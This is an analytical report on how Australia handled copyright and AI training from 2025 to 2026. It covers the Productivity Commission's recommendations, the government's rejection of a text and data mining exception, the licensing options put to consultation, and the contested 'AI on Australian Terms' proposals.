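### The Commission's verdict on each option

The Productivity Commission decided that it was too soon for a copyright exception for AI training. An exception might undercut licensing deals that were just emerging, and it would be hard to undo, because repealing the law would not remove what models had already learned. The Commission also considered limiting an exception to open web material, but the same newspaper article can appear online and in print, so the exception would cover some works that owners already license.

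Its reasoning was less complete on non-commercial uses. CSIRO, the national science agency, and a group representing schools both wanted a non-commercial exception. CSIRO said uncertainty about the fairness factors made it difficult for researchers to rely on the existing exception for research or study. The schools group said the education licence made schools pay even for online material with no commercial value.

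The Commission noted that research is hard to separate from commercial use because it often leads to commercial products, and suggested that clarifying the research exception might be enough. But it gave no separate verdict on research. The omission is notable because its interim report had identified research institutions as among those most likely to benefit, and a narrow exception would threaten the licensing market less.

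Extended collective licensing had clearer advantages, because it could cover open web material and still leave publishers free to make their own deals, but the Commission did not recommend it. The collecting society would have to keep records on up to hundreds of millions of websites and divide the fees among their owners. Australia would also need a workable opt-out, which the EU has struggled to design. If training remained free overseas, developers might still go there rather than pay an Australian society.

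It advised the government to wait and monitor the three uncertainties for three years. If they remained unresolved, the government "could" then set up an independent review of copyright and AI, which might consider whether copyright is still the best way to encourage new work.

The Commission called waiting the "productivity maximising option", a strong claim given that it had no modelling of the alternatives for Australia. The better argument for waiting is that it keeps every option open, since an exception would be hard to reverse. Waiting still has drawbacks, mainly for researchers who can't rely on the current law and for creators whose work overseas developers keep using without payment.

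### What changed between the two reports

Between August and December, the Commission moved from asking whether Australia should have an exception to advising against one for now. The government had already ruled an exception out by then. The Commission had never recommended one.

The final report also replaces the short case study with a full chapter on copyright, and it gives much more weight to creators' incomes and licensing. The creative sector seems to have influenced these changes. The Commission said the hundreds of submissions on a copyright exception had been very important in forming its final view.

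The final report gave the technology industry's case more support on one point. The Commission had previously been unsure whether copyright law affected where companies train large models, but it now argued that the difficulty of licensing the open web made Australia less attractive for training them.

By November 2026 the government was considering statutory licensing, extended collective licensing and licensing quotas, according to a letter to the prime minister from the Digital Creators Coalition (2026). The coalition, an alliance of creative industry groups, opposed these ideas.

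## The government's refusal, the reference group and the 2026 licensing proposals

In *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges* (26 October 2025), Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled out a text and data mining exception, six weeks before the Productivity Commission finished its final report. She said the exception would let AI developers use Australian creators' works "for free and without permission".

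Rowland did not promise to leave the law alone. She said the government was consulting on possible updates, and she asked the Copyright and AI Reference Group (CAIRG) to discuss three subjects:

- whether to create a paid collective licensing framework for AI or keep relying on voluntary licences;
- how copyright applies to material that people generate with AI;
- whether a small claims forum could make it cheaper to enforce copyright in lower-value cases.

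This left room for a scheme in which developers pay but copyright owners can't refuse.

Creative groups welcomed the decision. The Australian Arts Review's *Federal Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges* quoted Claire Pullen of the Australian Writers' Guild, who applauded the government for resisting companies that "want to strip-mine our culture and content". SBS reported that advocates also wanted more protection against copyright theft, which the decision could not provide because it left the law unchanged. The Tech Council, which had wanted the exception, looked to CAIRG for a compromise.

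### The reference group and DIGI's place in it

Mark Dreyfus, then Attorney-General, announced the Copyright and AI Reference Group (CAIRG) on 5 December 2023. It grew out of a year of copyright roundtables in which the government heard from more than 50 organisations, according to the Attorney-General's Department. Copyright Agency's *Copyright and AI Reference Group (CAIRG) update* (2024) records that the group had 61 members by April 2024. Twenty of them sit on a steering committee that tests ideas before the department takes them to the other members.

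The Attorney-General's Department's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG)* lists DIGI among the organisations and individuals that have participated in the group or expressed interest in participating, so it doesn't establish that DIGI attended a meeting or answered a consultation. DIGI is not on the steering committee, where the Tech Council, the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA) and the Business Council of Australia represent technology and business. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Yahoo, all DIGI members, are on the wider list in their own right.

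CAIRG informs the Attorney-General's Department, which advises the government, but CAIRG has no power to make decisions. Under the governance framework in the department's *Copyright and AI Reference Group*, participants may use what they hear at meetings but may not reveal who said it. The department also keeps written views anonymous unless the participant consents. Participants can publish their own submissions, and several have, but DIGI could have taken a firm position on licensing in this forum without leaving a public record.

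The group's early work was mostly fact-finding. In May 2024 the department sent participants a questionnaire about how people use copyright material as an input to AI and what Australia should aim to achieve. While it was open, the Tech Council organised a technical session at which Google explained how developers train large language models and Canva, an Australian design software company, discussed using AI models. The Attorney-General's Department (2024) reported on the survey that September. A second consultation covered whether any problems with transparency about copyright material needed urgent action, and the department presented the results in March 2025.

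CAIRG met again on 28 October 2025, two days after Rowland's announcement, to discuss the three new priorities. The department then sent participants a consultation paper and asked for replies by 11 December.

### Options A, B and C

According to Thomsons' summary, the consultation paper offered three options for AI training: keep relying on voluntary licences (Option A), create a statutory licence (Option B) or allow extended collective licences (Option C).

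The department acknowledged problems with all three licensing options, including the effect of opt-outs on the value of an extended licence. Negotiating voluntary licences takes time and money, which is hardest on small developers. A statutory licence would give Australian developers unusual legal certainty, but might disadvantage them against competitors who can train for free overseas.

The published responses did not divide neatly between technology and the arts. AIIA, a separate lobby group from DIGI, supported Option A and opposed the other two. AIIA argued in its *Submission on the Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025) that a statutory licence would lead developers and copyright owners to fight over rates when they could be making deals. It cited OpenAI's agreements with News Corp, the Financial Times, TIME and Axel Springer, and Amazon's with The New York Times. Those agreements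 are all with large publishers, while small websites are the hardest to license.

Copyright Agency also preferred the status quo because it saw no market failure for text and images. Its reasons probably differed from AIIA's. Voluntary licensing preserves a copyright owner's right to refuse, while a technology company that can train in the United States loses little if Australia's rules stay the same.

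Copyright Agency conceded that developers have little incentive to buy licences when nobody can see what they have used and the risk of being caught seems small. It suggested that the government encourage licensing through purchasing rules, conditions on AI funding and tax incentives. These measures could influence Australian projects that want government money or contracts, but would have less effect on a large American developer.

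Screenrights chose Option C, citing a survey of its members and its research on extended licensing in other countries.

The Business Council of Australia's *Submission to Attorney-General's Department's consultation on copyright and AI* called for copyright owners to have "maximum autonomy" to make voluntary deals and opt out of AI training. The call for an opt-out is hard to reconcile with Option A, because an owner who must give permission before anyone copies a work has no need to opt out. An opt-out is useful only where the law already allows training by default or developers are ignoring the law.

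### Investment offers and the Prime Minister's promise

The government's public position had changed little by April 2026. On 1 April the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to a Senate inquiry into AI that had reported in November 2024. In the passage on copyright, reproduced in Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026), the government repeated that it was not considering a text and data mining exception and was working with stakeholders on other solutions.

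Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia AI copyright fight* that by July, AI companies including Anthropic were offering the prospect of billions of dollars in data centres if Australia changed the law to let them train on local work, and that the governing Labor Party was divided over it. According to So, AI companies had also pitched a fund for creatives, which met with pushback.

Like a statutory licence, a fund can pay creators without giving them any say over the use of their work or its price.

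Prime Minister Anthony Albanese appeared to reject that approach in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July. He said no company should use Australian books, music, art or news to train AI "without the artist's control", as AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026) reports. According to the Digital Creators Coalition, he said this included control over the price and value of the work, and called anything less "theft".

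The music industry took the speech as an endorsement of voluntary licensing. Annabelle Herd, head of the record industry association ARIA, told AI companies it was time "to get on with licensing" (Jenke, 2026, *'Copyright Is Not Up For Negotiation'*).

Albanese also announced an Office of AI and plans for mandatory rules for large data centres, which would have to supply as much power to the grid as they used. *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026), by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, noted that he did not settle the copyright question. Industry minister Tim Ayres said there would be "a stalemate" without government leadership. *No free pass for AI*, by the law firm Hamilton Locke, reported that the government wanted to "unlock AI training in Australia" and was still considering statutory, collective and voluntary licensing. The firm did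 not expect draft legislation before 2027.

Enabling AI training in Australia while letting every artist set their own price would be difficult. Developers would still face much the same licensing problem as before, but without that control for artists, the Prime Minister's promise would be kept only if interpreted loosely.

### The "AI on Australian Terms" proposals

On 15 September 2026 David Pocock, an independent senator, tabled confidential consultation documents titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age described two models.

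| | Deal threshold | Collective licence |
|---|---|---|
| What gives a developer permission to train | Paid deals with enough rights companies | Deals with rights holders' organisations and collecting societies |
| What the developer may then use | Any unprotected Australian material | Work by members and by non-members in the same industry |
| Who has a deal | The companies that sign | The organisation or society, on behalf of the industry |
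| How a creator opts out | By digitally protecting the work | By digitally protecting the work |

Under the deal threshold, a developer that had signed agreements with enough newspaper groups and record labels could also train on the work of people who had signed nothing. These could include a poet who publishes on her own website and has never joined a collecting society. Information Age's account mentions no payment to people in her position.

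Under the collective licence, the developer would need a deal with an organisation that licenses text. The organisation's licence would cover the poet even though she is not a member, and she could presumably claim part of the fee. She would have no say in the price, and the organisation could pay her only if it knew she existed. This second model closely resembles Option C in the 2025 consultation paper. The first model seems to be new and is much more generous to developers.

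The poet could keep her work out of either scheme by protecting it, but it is unclear what would count as protection. In its letter, the News/Media Alliance expected either a burdensome registry or technical instructions such as robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a website to avoid. The file applies only to the poet's own website, so it wouldn't keep her poem out of a training dataset if an admirer had copied it onto an unprotected blog. A registry of works could solve that problem, but only if developers could reliably match each copy to an entry.

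Later accounts of the proposals differ. In November, Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) described the two options as paying into a central fund for creators and securing a minimum number of deals. The News/Media Alliance letter treated the fund, the minimum number of deals and extended collective licensing as separate ideas. The minimum number of deals appears in all these accounts, so it is probably the most stable part of the plan. The fund may be a replacement for extended collective licensing or a third option.

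### An exception with an opt-out?

Critics from across the Senate accused the government of bringing back the exception it had ruled out. Pocock said the plan "flips the protection on copyright" and that ministers were telling the public one thing while consulting on another. Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal affairs spokesperson, called it a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens accused the government of secretly consulting on how to appease technology companies.

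The criticism is largely right about the default, because an owner who does nothing currently keeps the right to refuse but could lose it under either model. The EU's commercial exception works in much the same way, and many of its problems with opt-outs would probably arise in Australia too.

However, the proposals differ from a plain exception because developers would have to pay someone. Rowland had ruled out an exception that was both free and without permission. Developers would pay for a collective licence, and a body representing creators would negotiate it, so their use would not be entirely without permission. The deal threshold is closer to what she rejected, because a developer might use most of the material without paying its owners.

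The proposals are harder to reconcile with Albanese's speech. An opt-out gives artists some control over whether developers use their work, but artists who stay in do not set the price under either model. The government responded that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation. The documents list those two aims among their principles, along with certainty for everyone, including AI companies.

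AI companies' main answer was that they could not realistically negotiate with every creator, and OpenAI and Anthropic had sought concessions on that ground. Mediaweek's *OpenAI's Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted copyright law changed before it would consider training models in Australia. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, reportedly called copyright a "gating problem".

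Dean Ormston, chief executive of APRA AMCOS, replied that investment conditional on a country rewriting its intellectual property law "is not investment". He said his organisation wanted AI training to happen in Australia under licence, and he invited developers to negotiate a price. His answer is reasonable for music but not for the open web.

The week Pocock tabled the documents, Anthropic signed its first Australian data centre deal, reportedly to lease part of a proposed $32 billion hub in Queensland. Unless the law changes, it is expected to use the site to run its Claude models rather than train them. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to become a major customer of an Australian data centre. Both companies were therefore willing to commit to data centres under the existing law, although they might commit to more if they could also train models there.

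### Objections from overseas

The proposals drew opposition from abroad because they could affect foreign works copied in Australia. In a letter of 19 October, the News/Media Alliance warned that Australia could become a place to "launder infringement worldwide". Three days later, all 23 members of a British coalition urged the Australian government not to introduce an opt-out, according to the Creators' Rights Alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reports that Britain had dropped a similar idea after musicians including Paul McCartney and Elton John fought it.

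The Authors Guild's *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books* (2026) told American writers that the change would apply to authors from anywhere. Information Age, by contrast, described the deal threshold as covering Australian material. The difference matters to developers because permission to use only Australian works would not let them train a general-purpose model in Sydney. Most of the training data would come from other countries and still need licences.

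In its letter of 2 November, the Digital Creators Coalition argued that several parts of the plan would breach Australia's treaty obligations, including its free trade agreement with the United States. It said a fund only for Australians would violate "national treatment", the duty to treat the other country's rights holders the same as one's own. The government could meet this objection by opening the fund to foreign rights holders, but the money would then have to be shared among many more people.

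The coalition also predicted that the voluntary licensing market would cease. That is plausible under a fund, since a developer that has already paid for access has little reason to negotiate. It is less convincing under the deal threshold, which requires some deals. Developers would more likely sign the cheapest agreements that met the minimum and then stop.

Its warning that other countries might block models trained in Australia is more speculative. Australians already use models trained overseas under looser copyright rules, and it is not obvious that the United States or the EU would be stricter with Australian ones.

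The coalition pointed out that India had considered a statutory licence for AI training but had not gone ahead after opposition from the US government, creators and the technology sector. India's experience, like AIIA's submission, suggests that technology companies may dislike such a licence as much as creators do, because it would compel companies to pay and creators to allow access to their work.

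### The position in late 2026

Rod Sims, a former chair of Australia's competition regulator, joined the critics in November. He had led work on the News Media Bargaining Code, which pushed Google and Meta into paying Australian media companies. He told a country newspaper association that the proposals could make Australia a "tax haven" for AI companies, and urged the government to either require commercial negotiations or leave disputes to the courts.

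He argued that copyright law seemed to have the same effect on AI training in Australia as in the United States, but this understates the difference fair use makes. He was more persuasive, at least about publishers and record labels, when he said that AI companies would have far fewer suppliers to deal with than a supermarket does, yet seemed unwilling to deal with them.

Sims also said that overseas rights holders might bring a constitutional challenge, arguing that the proposals would acquire property other than "on just terms". Australia's existing statutory licences also override an owner's refusal, but they provide for fair payment. The deal threshold could be more vulnerable to a challenge if it left some owners unpaid.

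By early December 2026 the government did not appear to have chosen a model or published draft legislation. DIGI appears to have made no public comment on the proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most prominent in the 2026 campaign, do not appear to be DIGI members.
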